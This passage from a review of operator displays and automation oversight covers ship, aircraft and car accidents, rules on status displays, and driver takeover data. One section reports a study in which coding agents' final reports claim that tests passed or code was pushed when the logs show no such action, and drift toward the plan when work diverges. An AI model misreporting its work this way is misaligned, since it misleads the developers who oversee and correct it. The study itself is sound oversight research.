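| **Patriot** | Possibly, if the figure allowed for how rare missiles were | Probably not, because the crew had one minute and no outside confirmation |
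| **Uber** | Possibly, with a sound, but at the cost of false alarms | Yes, by reporting that the software could not classify an object ahead |

A confidence figure would have been useless or misleading in both New Zealand groundings. The Manawanui's autopilot held a heading of 340 degrees until the ship reached the reef. An accurate estimate of its chance of holding that heading would have been close to 100%, but the officer no longer wanted that heading. In the terms of *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, the problem was alignment with the user's intent. A system on the bridge can easily detect such a conflict without measuring confidence. If someone turns the wheel or moves a thruster control while the autopilot is steering, the system can display "Autopilot on: manual steering has no effect".

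An alarm with a threshold on the difference between ordered and actual thruster angles would also have detected trouble on the Manawanui. It would have needed a delay of a few seconds, because ordinary manoeuvres produce brief differences. Its wording would have mattered as much as its threshold, because the message "thruster not responding" would have supported the crew's mistaken belief that the equipment had failed.

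The Royal Majesty grounding is the strongest case for a threshold. A receiver that has lost its satellites cannot measure how far the ship has drifted, but it can calculate the uncertainty in the ship's position from an assumed drift rate. At half a mile an hour, an alarm set for two miles of uncertainty would have alerted the officers after four hours, about thirty hours before the grounding. The alarm would have needed to sound until someone acknowledged it, because the officers had already missed a one-second chirp.

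The Asiana crew had a low-speed alert, but it sounded about eleven seconds before impact, which left too little time for the engines to produce enough power. A threshold ten knots below the intended approach speed would have triggered the alert sooner, but it would also have interrupted some approaches when gusts briefly slowed the aircraft. The NTSB recommended designing alerts that account for the phase of flight, because a speed and power setting that are safe at high altitude can be dangerous near the ground.

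An alert whenever the Uber car's software changed its classification of an object ahead could have given the operator about five seconds to react. Nobody can tell from the accident how often such an alert would have sounded on an uneventful drive. If it had sounded every few minutes, the operator might have learned to ignore it.

A running record of past performance would probably not have helped in any of these accidents. Shortly before the Aratere grounded, its record would have shown 83 completed crossings. The Manawanui's autopilot had kept to the courses set for it. A good record would only have encouraged the crews to keep relying on systems whose current state they had misunderstood.

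### Hindsight, missing counts and no second display

An investigator studying a saved screen already knows which number on it mattered, so the display can easily seem clearer than it was to the operator. Readers of the Manawanui timeline learn from its first row that the autopilot was on. The officer had to work this out while the ship approached a reef, an alarm sounded and his supervisor suggested other manoeuvres.

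Hindsight also affects claims about what would have prevented an accident. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission judged it "very likely" that a crew trained in the two takeover rules would have regained control of the Aratere in time. In its reports, that phrase means a probability above 90%. This is an informed judgement, but nobody can check its calibration, because the grounding happened once, to a crew without the training.

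Investigators can find it just as hard to establish what operators believed. The commission's findings cannot be used in court, which should make witnesses more willing to admit mistakes. But Samoa News' *Naval officers charged over HMNZS Manawanui sinking* reports that three of the navy's officers faced a court martial, on charges that included negligently causing the loss of a ship. A remark recorded at the time is therefore better evidence than a later interview. As the Manawanui's crew regained control, the recorder picked up someone saying "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

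gCaptain's account of the interim findings gives the distance the Manawanui travelled after first touching the reef as 635 metres, but the final report gives it as 365 metres. The lower figure is more plausible because the final report's positions for the first contact and the stranding are about 310 metres apart.

Accident reports seldom include the occasions when the same display worked, but the Manawanui's recorder captured two. In the eleven minutes before the failed turn, the crew switched from autopilot to manual steering twice without trouble. They knew how to do it, and whatever the controls showed was sufficient both times. To judge the display, an investigator would need to know how often in a year crews forgot to switch, including unreported lapses they noticed within seconds.

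The Defense Science Board's task force estimated that, with 41,000 aircraft sorties and 60 Patriot deployments, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An error that was very rare per observation could still have produced several tragedies. The error was serious, but the accidents don't show that the software was usually wrong.

A count of operations can still mislead. Radio New Zealand quotes KiwiRail's figure of 1,388 crossings by the Aratere between its return to service after the grounding and its retirement. The ship did not ground in any of them, compared with one grounding in the 84 crossings before the remedies, but this difference is weak evidence that the remedies reduced the risk. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per crossing throughout, the ship would have had a 25% chance of completing all 1,388 later crossings safely. The grounding is also weak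 evidence about the earlier risk, because nobody would be counting these crossings if it had not happened. Judging the takeover controls would require a count of how often someone tried to take control from the autopilot with the rudder commands out of line, rather than a count of crossings, and no such figure has been published.

An accident also involves only one display. The Aratere came closer than most cases to allowing a comparison, because the manufacturer changed the console screen in July 2025 or soon afterwards. But the same modification widened the permitted mismatch, and the operator had also revised its training. The ship retired in August 2025, within seven weeks of the failed transfer. Even a perfect record over that period could not have separated the effect of the new message from those of the wider limit and the training. Researchers could isolate the message's effect by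 staging the same failed takeover in a simulator, for crews with equal training and the same permitted mismatch, and showing the message to only half of the crews.

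## Systems in use: required displays, observed behaviour and operators' views

Rules require some of the information on an operator's display. The rules for weapons, AI systems and cars mostly concern machine state, such as whether the machine is on and when a person has to act. None of the four rules described here requires a numerical confidence level or a live performance figure.

### What the rules require

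The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It requires their interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, "provide transparent feedback on system status" and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The earlier version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), called for "traceable" feedback. Neither wording specifies which aspects of status to show. A display that labelled an aircraft as a missile, without indicating how uncertain the label was, could arguably satisfy both.

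The directive mentions thresholds in its provisions on research and testing rather than those on displays. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing research priorities that include setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also requires a weapon to stop or obtain further input from its operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits. Such a weapon has to detect that it has reached a limit, but the interface rules do not require it to show beforehand how close it is.

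This policy may soon change. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes an early June memorandum in which the president told US security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

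Bloomberg also found that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. If operators move from initiating actions to monitoring them, they will depend more on the display, because they will no longer have to form their own judgement before the system acts.

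The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in recruitment and in running electricity and water supplies. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy expected from testing. This is a reliability figure given in advance, like the ones Barg-Walkow and Rogers tested, but operators will see it only if the organisation passes it on.

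*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what Article 14 requires the people overseeing the system to be able to do: understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (in the act's words, "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output), interpret the output, override it and stop the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this into a checklist for employers. It gives confidence scores as one example of information that might help, but the act leaves the choice of information open.

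Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions even when a prompt told them to verify every recommendation. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure excludes the errors that the AI system prevented, so it does not show whether the assistance did more harm than good.

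These duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The act excludes military systems. For cars, aircraft and ships' equipment, it mostly leaves the detailed requirements to those industries' own rules.

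Two United Nations regulations cover cars in the countries that apply them, which do not include the United States. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, is for cars that drive themselves in lane under set conditions and then hand back control. The car must show whether the system is on, report failures and alert the driver when it is time to take over. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, is for systems that steer and control speed under the driver's constant supervision. The car must display the system's status, monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn a driver who is not.

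If a rule required only a confidence figure, a machine could comply by always displaying its average success rate, which wouldn't help operators tell likely successes from likely failures. Regulators would have to specify how well the figure must separate the two and under what conditions to test it. Requiring a status display is simpler, but the accidents show that operators can miss or misunderstand a correct mode label.

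### Drivers taking over on ordinary roads

Unlike accident investigations, which start from a failure, recordings of everyday driving also include takeovers that ended well. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The clips come from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each 20-second clip is centred on the moment the automation switched off and combines video of the road with records of the car's motion and the driver's actions.

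Drivers often switch off the automation for ordinary reasons, such as turning at a junction, so Wang and Zhou reviewed the clips by hand and kept 6,206 in which the driver continued along the lane or behind another car. In 65.6% of the kept clips that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off.

This does not mean that two-thirds of drivers anticipated trouble, because the median gap between the driver's action and the switch-off was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake commonly switches the automation off. The timing still matters for displays. Simulator studies usually measure how drivers respond to a takeover request, but on the road drivers can take over without one, and the display then has to help them notice a problem that the car has not reported.

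The risk of a collision often rose briefly after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

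Some of this follows from the geometry. Wang and Zhou show that time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + (gap × relative deceleration) / (closing speed)²

A car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of six seconds. That time starts to rise only when the car is slowing by more than 0.83 m/s² relative to the one ahead. At the same distance and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it must slow by more than 3.3 m/s², which is fairly hard braking. The time to collision therefore keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough, even if taking over was the right decision. The data do not show that taking over added to the danger, because there is no record of what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

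Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the most dangerous cases. In 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path, and in 97 of those the vehicle was visible on the video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded data. A display of what the car had detected might have alerted the driver to such an error, and might also have helped the test-track drivers who hit an object in plain view. But the recordings do not show which vehicle the factory systems had selected to follow, so some cars may have detected the vehicle correctly despite the errors in the recorded data.

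Drivers also seem to take over when the car brakes less than a person would. To test this, Wang and Zhou used looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. From 822 cases in which drivers kept following the same vehicle after taking over, they estimated how hard people brake:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

At 25 m/s, with a 30-metre gap closing at 5 m/s, looming is 0.17 per second and the equation gives braking of about 2.7 m/s². The full equation also includes a delay of about a third of a second. For each moment under automation, Wang and Zhou used it to simulate how a person would have driven during the preceding second, then compared the simulated looming with the actual looming.

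Each extra 0.01 per second of looming, compared with the simulated driver, was associated with about 20% higher odds that the automation would be off within the next quarter of a second. If the car is closing a 50-metre gap at 5 metres per second, when a person would have slowed enough to be closing it at 4, the excess is 0.02 per second and the odds are about 44% higher. A car could calculate this excess continuously and show the driver when it was braking later than people usually do. However, the measure added little predictive power to simpler ones such as closing speed. It raised the model's chance of ranking a moment just before a takeover above another moment only from 75.6% to 76.5%.

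The clips show only takeovers, which are hits or false alarms in signal detection terms, so they cannot be used to estimate how often drivers should have taken over but did not (misses). The drivers were also unusual because their cars had openpilot, driving software that owners install themselves. Openpilot controlled the car in about a third of the clips. In the rest, the factory system was in control and openpilot only recorded it.

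Studies of where drivers look come closer to measuring missed opportunities. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021) found that drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than after they had taken over. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) followed 20 drivers, half of whom had a car that could steer itself within its lane. After a month, drivers using that feature were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking their hands off the wheel. A twenty-minute simulator session would miss this change over time, though the evidence comes from only ten people and one model of car.

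Comparisons between automated and manual driving are less reliable, because drivers choose when to use the automation. Suppose drivers look away 20% of the time on quiet motorways and 10% of the time on busy roads, whether or not the automation is on. If 80% of automated driving but only 30% of manual driving takes place on quiet motorways, drivers will look away 18% of the time with automation and 13% without it. The automation will appear to distract them even though it has no effect. Researchers can compare similar roads, but they cannot match everything that led the driver to switch the automation on.

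Drivers can also be wrong about whether the automation is on. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes an American football coach who had used Tesla's system for years. He bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming that the system was engaged, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. The Manawanui's crew made the opposite mistake when they believed they were steering by hand. One driver's account does not show how common the error is, and recordings cannot easily show this either, because they capture the car's mode but not the driver's belief about it.

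### Why field trials are missing

None of this driving research tests a display of machine confidence. In aviation, shipping, defence and industry, no published field trial appears to have compared operators who used such a display in their normal work with operators who did not. The closest work may be *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month action research study of interfaces for overseeing AI. In action research, investigators change a working practice together with the people who do the work and study what happens, usually without a comparison group.

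Because failures are rare, a proper trial requires many hours of operation. Suppose operators need to intervene once every 1,000 hours, and handle 80% of these cases well with the old display and 90% with the new one. Researchers would need about 200 cases with each display, or 400,000 hours of operation in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. A large airline or a car manufacturer could collect that many hours, but a ferry company could not. Smaller trials could still measure how often operators look at the display and whether they keep doing so after several months.

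### Reports that an AI agent writes about itself

Coding agents are AI systems that carry out programming tasks by reading and editing files and running commands. Developers who supervise them have a different kind of display, a message the agent writes when it finishes, describing what it has done. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with logs of the agents' actions. The data covered 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects, with 355,942 recorded actions.

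A language model split each final message into separate claims, such as "I updated the configuration file". Software then searched the log for an action that matched each claim. If a claim named a file or command, a text search could usually find the match, and a language model judged most of the remaining claims. In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions.

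The 9.4% figure is not as bad as it sounds, partly because the method matched each claim in a report to at most one action. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so the claims could account for no more than 7% of the actions, even if one of them was "I updated all twelve test files". A useful summary also leaves out most of the files an agent opened and the searches it ran. The figure shows how condensed the reports are, but not how much the developer needed to know and was not told.

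In a second test, a language model read only the report and tried to list the kinds of action in the log. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. This measure also penalises short reports, since a reader who correctly listed four of 59 actions would score only 0.13.

The comparison with the agents' plans is more worrying, because it suggests that reports are most likely to mislead developers when the work has not gone as expected. Many agents state their plans before they start, and on average they left 28% of the planned steps undone. When agents kept to their plans, their reports tended to match what they had done. The further they departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions).

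Part of that correlation may come from how the researchers calculated it. A log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly, which raises both measures. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the result, but that doesn't account for the variety of actions in the log. The measure is also coarse because a typical report contains only four claims.

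The researchers checked by hand whether the log supported 99 of the claims. Some were plainly unsupported:

| Claim in the agent's report | What the log contained |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | Searches through test files, but no command to run the tests |
| Changes pushed to the shared copy of the code | Edits and status checks, but no push |
| A request created for others to review the changes | Checks on an earlier test run, but no such request |

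A person checking the 99 claims against the log found 36 supported, while the language model classified 66 as supported. Because of this disagreement, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion about how often reports are false. The hand-checked figure is not a reliable estimate either, because they chose the 99 claims to include every kind of verdict from the model.

These reports are produced differently from instrument readings. An altimeter measures air pressure and converts it to a height by a fixed rule, so an engineer can test it against known pressures and state its error. It shows the height even when the aircraft is too low. A language model generates its report from the text in its context, including its own plan and earlier remarks. It selects what to mention, and it can write "all tests pass" without a test result to support the claim. A misunderstanding that caused a mistake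 in the work can also affect the report.

Instruments can also mislead operators, as the Royal Majesty's position receiver did, but that receiver displayed "DR" (dead reckoning) when it lost its satellite signal. An agent that has skipped the tests may write as fluently as one that has run them. The agent's report also doesn't state a confidence level that the operator could check. "All tests pass" sounds certain even if the agent has only inferred it from the code.

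The log is closer to an instrument reading, because the software that runs the agent records each action as it happens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose showing the plan and the log beside the report, and marking any claimed result that has no check in the log. But showing more of the record may not be enough. They cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) in which people found basic logs cumbersome to check, and an interface meant to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

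The study examined only the agents' text and actions, so it does not show how developers respond to the reports. In sessions where developers later changed or removed some of the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than reports from other sessions. A developer could not have used a report's completeness to tell which work needed correcting. About 83% of the sessions used the same agent, Claude Code, and all involved programming, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

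### What operators say they want

Operators can explain worries that a recording does not reveal. Aalberg and Kongsvik, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates about the safety of autonomous ships. They identified twelve themes, according to the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. Officers wanted reliable automation that people could override, backup systems, enough crew to deal with emergencies, and long trials with crew on board. One suggested several independent systems that do the same job and check whether they agree, a comparison that would have exposed the Royal Majesty's error.

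None of the twelve themes concerns a machine that displays its confidence. People answering an open question write about what comes to mind, and few officers are likely to have seen such a display, so its absence from the themes does not mean they would reject one. Their concerns do suggest what information they would value. One officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres, because it might not take the bad-weather route that a crew would. A display could address that concern by showing the machine's limits, without giving a percentage.

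Aalberg had not expected so many officers to worry most about losing their own skills. One wrote that crews were becoming sluggish because they expected an alarm for everything. Bainbridge predicted both problems, and these officers report them from their own work. But the magazine's account gives no count of how many officers raised each theme, and the officers' reports don't measure whether their skills have declined.

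The survey also cannot establish whether the officers' low trust is justified. Norway's first large autonomous ferries were not due to enter service until autumn 2026, so the officers were mostly judging ships they had not worked with, and there was no reliability record to compare with their opinions. Their low trust does not show that they would rely too little on the automation once it was on their bridge, because trust predicts reliance poorly.

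Some drivers rely on automation because they doubt their own ability. Carscoops mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who has trouble seeing at night and says her car kept her from hitting a pedestrian. By the rule for relying on a machine, it is sensible for her to let the car act, because she is unlikely to do well driving by hand. But she is also a poor supervisor, because she may not see a hazard the car has missed. A warning that the car's confidence is low would help her only if she could then stop safely or hand over to someone else.

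Pilots in another study objected to judging a machine's trustworthiness during an emergency. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, showed three experienced pilots two mock-ups of an aid for choosing another airport when a passenger has a heart attack. One listed nearby airports and marked possible problems, such as a storm on the route. The other ranked the airports against limits the pilot had set, such as a flight under 40 minutes. It used green for a limit the airport would certainly meet, red for one it would certainly not meet, and paler shades for values close to the limit.

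The second mock-up combined thresholds with a display of confidence, but the pilots seemed to prefer the first. They wanted to know before an emergency began that they could depend on the system. One said he would not use it if he had to worry about whether it had missed something, because checking it would occupy him more than making the decision himself. In terms of the reliance rule, the effort of evaluating the aid would exceed the value of its advice.

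The pilots wanted to see where the aid's information came from because, as one airline pilot said, "we never trust something blindly". They disagreed about the colours. One thought green could cause over-trust, while another said a row of green would give him a good feeling about his choice. He had experienced only four or five diversions in twelve years, and said he would need to use the system on ordinary flights to be willing to use it in an emergency. Routine use would let pilots check its weather and runway information, but give them little evidence of how well it handles rare events.

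McGuirl and Sarter's instructor pilots, by contrast, used a changing confidence figure in the simulator and stalled less often. The tasks may explain the difference. A pilot can quickly reverse a wrong response to icing, whereas one who has diverted to the wrong airport may have no time to go elsewhere. The evidence for the objection is also much weaker than the evidence for the benefit. Storath and colleagues interviewed only three pilots, analysed the interviews loosely and described the study as work in progress. The pilots watched a demonstration instead of flying with the aid, so they could only say what they expected to do. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots' actions in a simulator could differ from what they said they would do.

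Interviews can uncover motives that experimenters did not anticipate. One pilot said that if a diversion went badly, he could use a screenshot to prove in court that he had followed a certified system. A pilot with that in mind might follow advice he doubted, and a record of his decisions would look the same as if he had trusted it.
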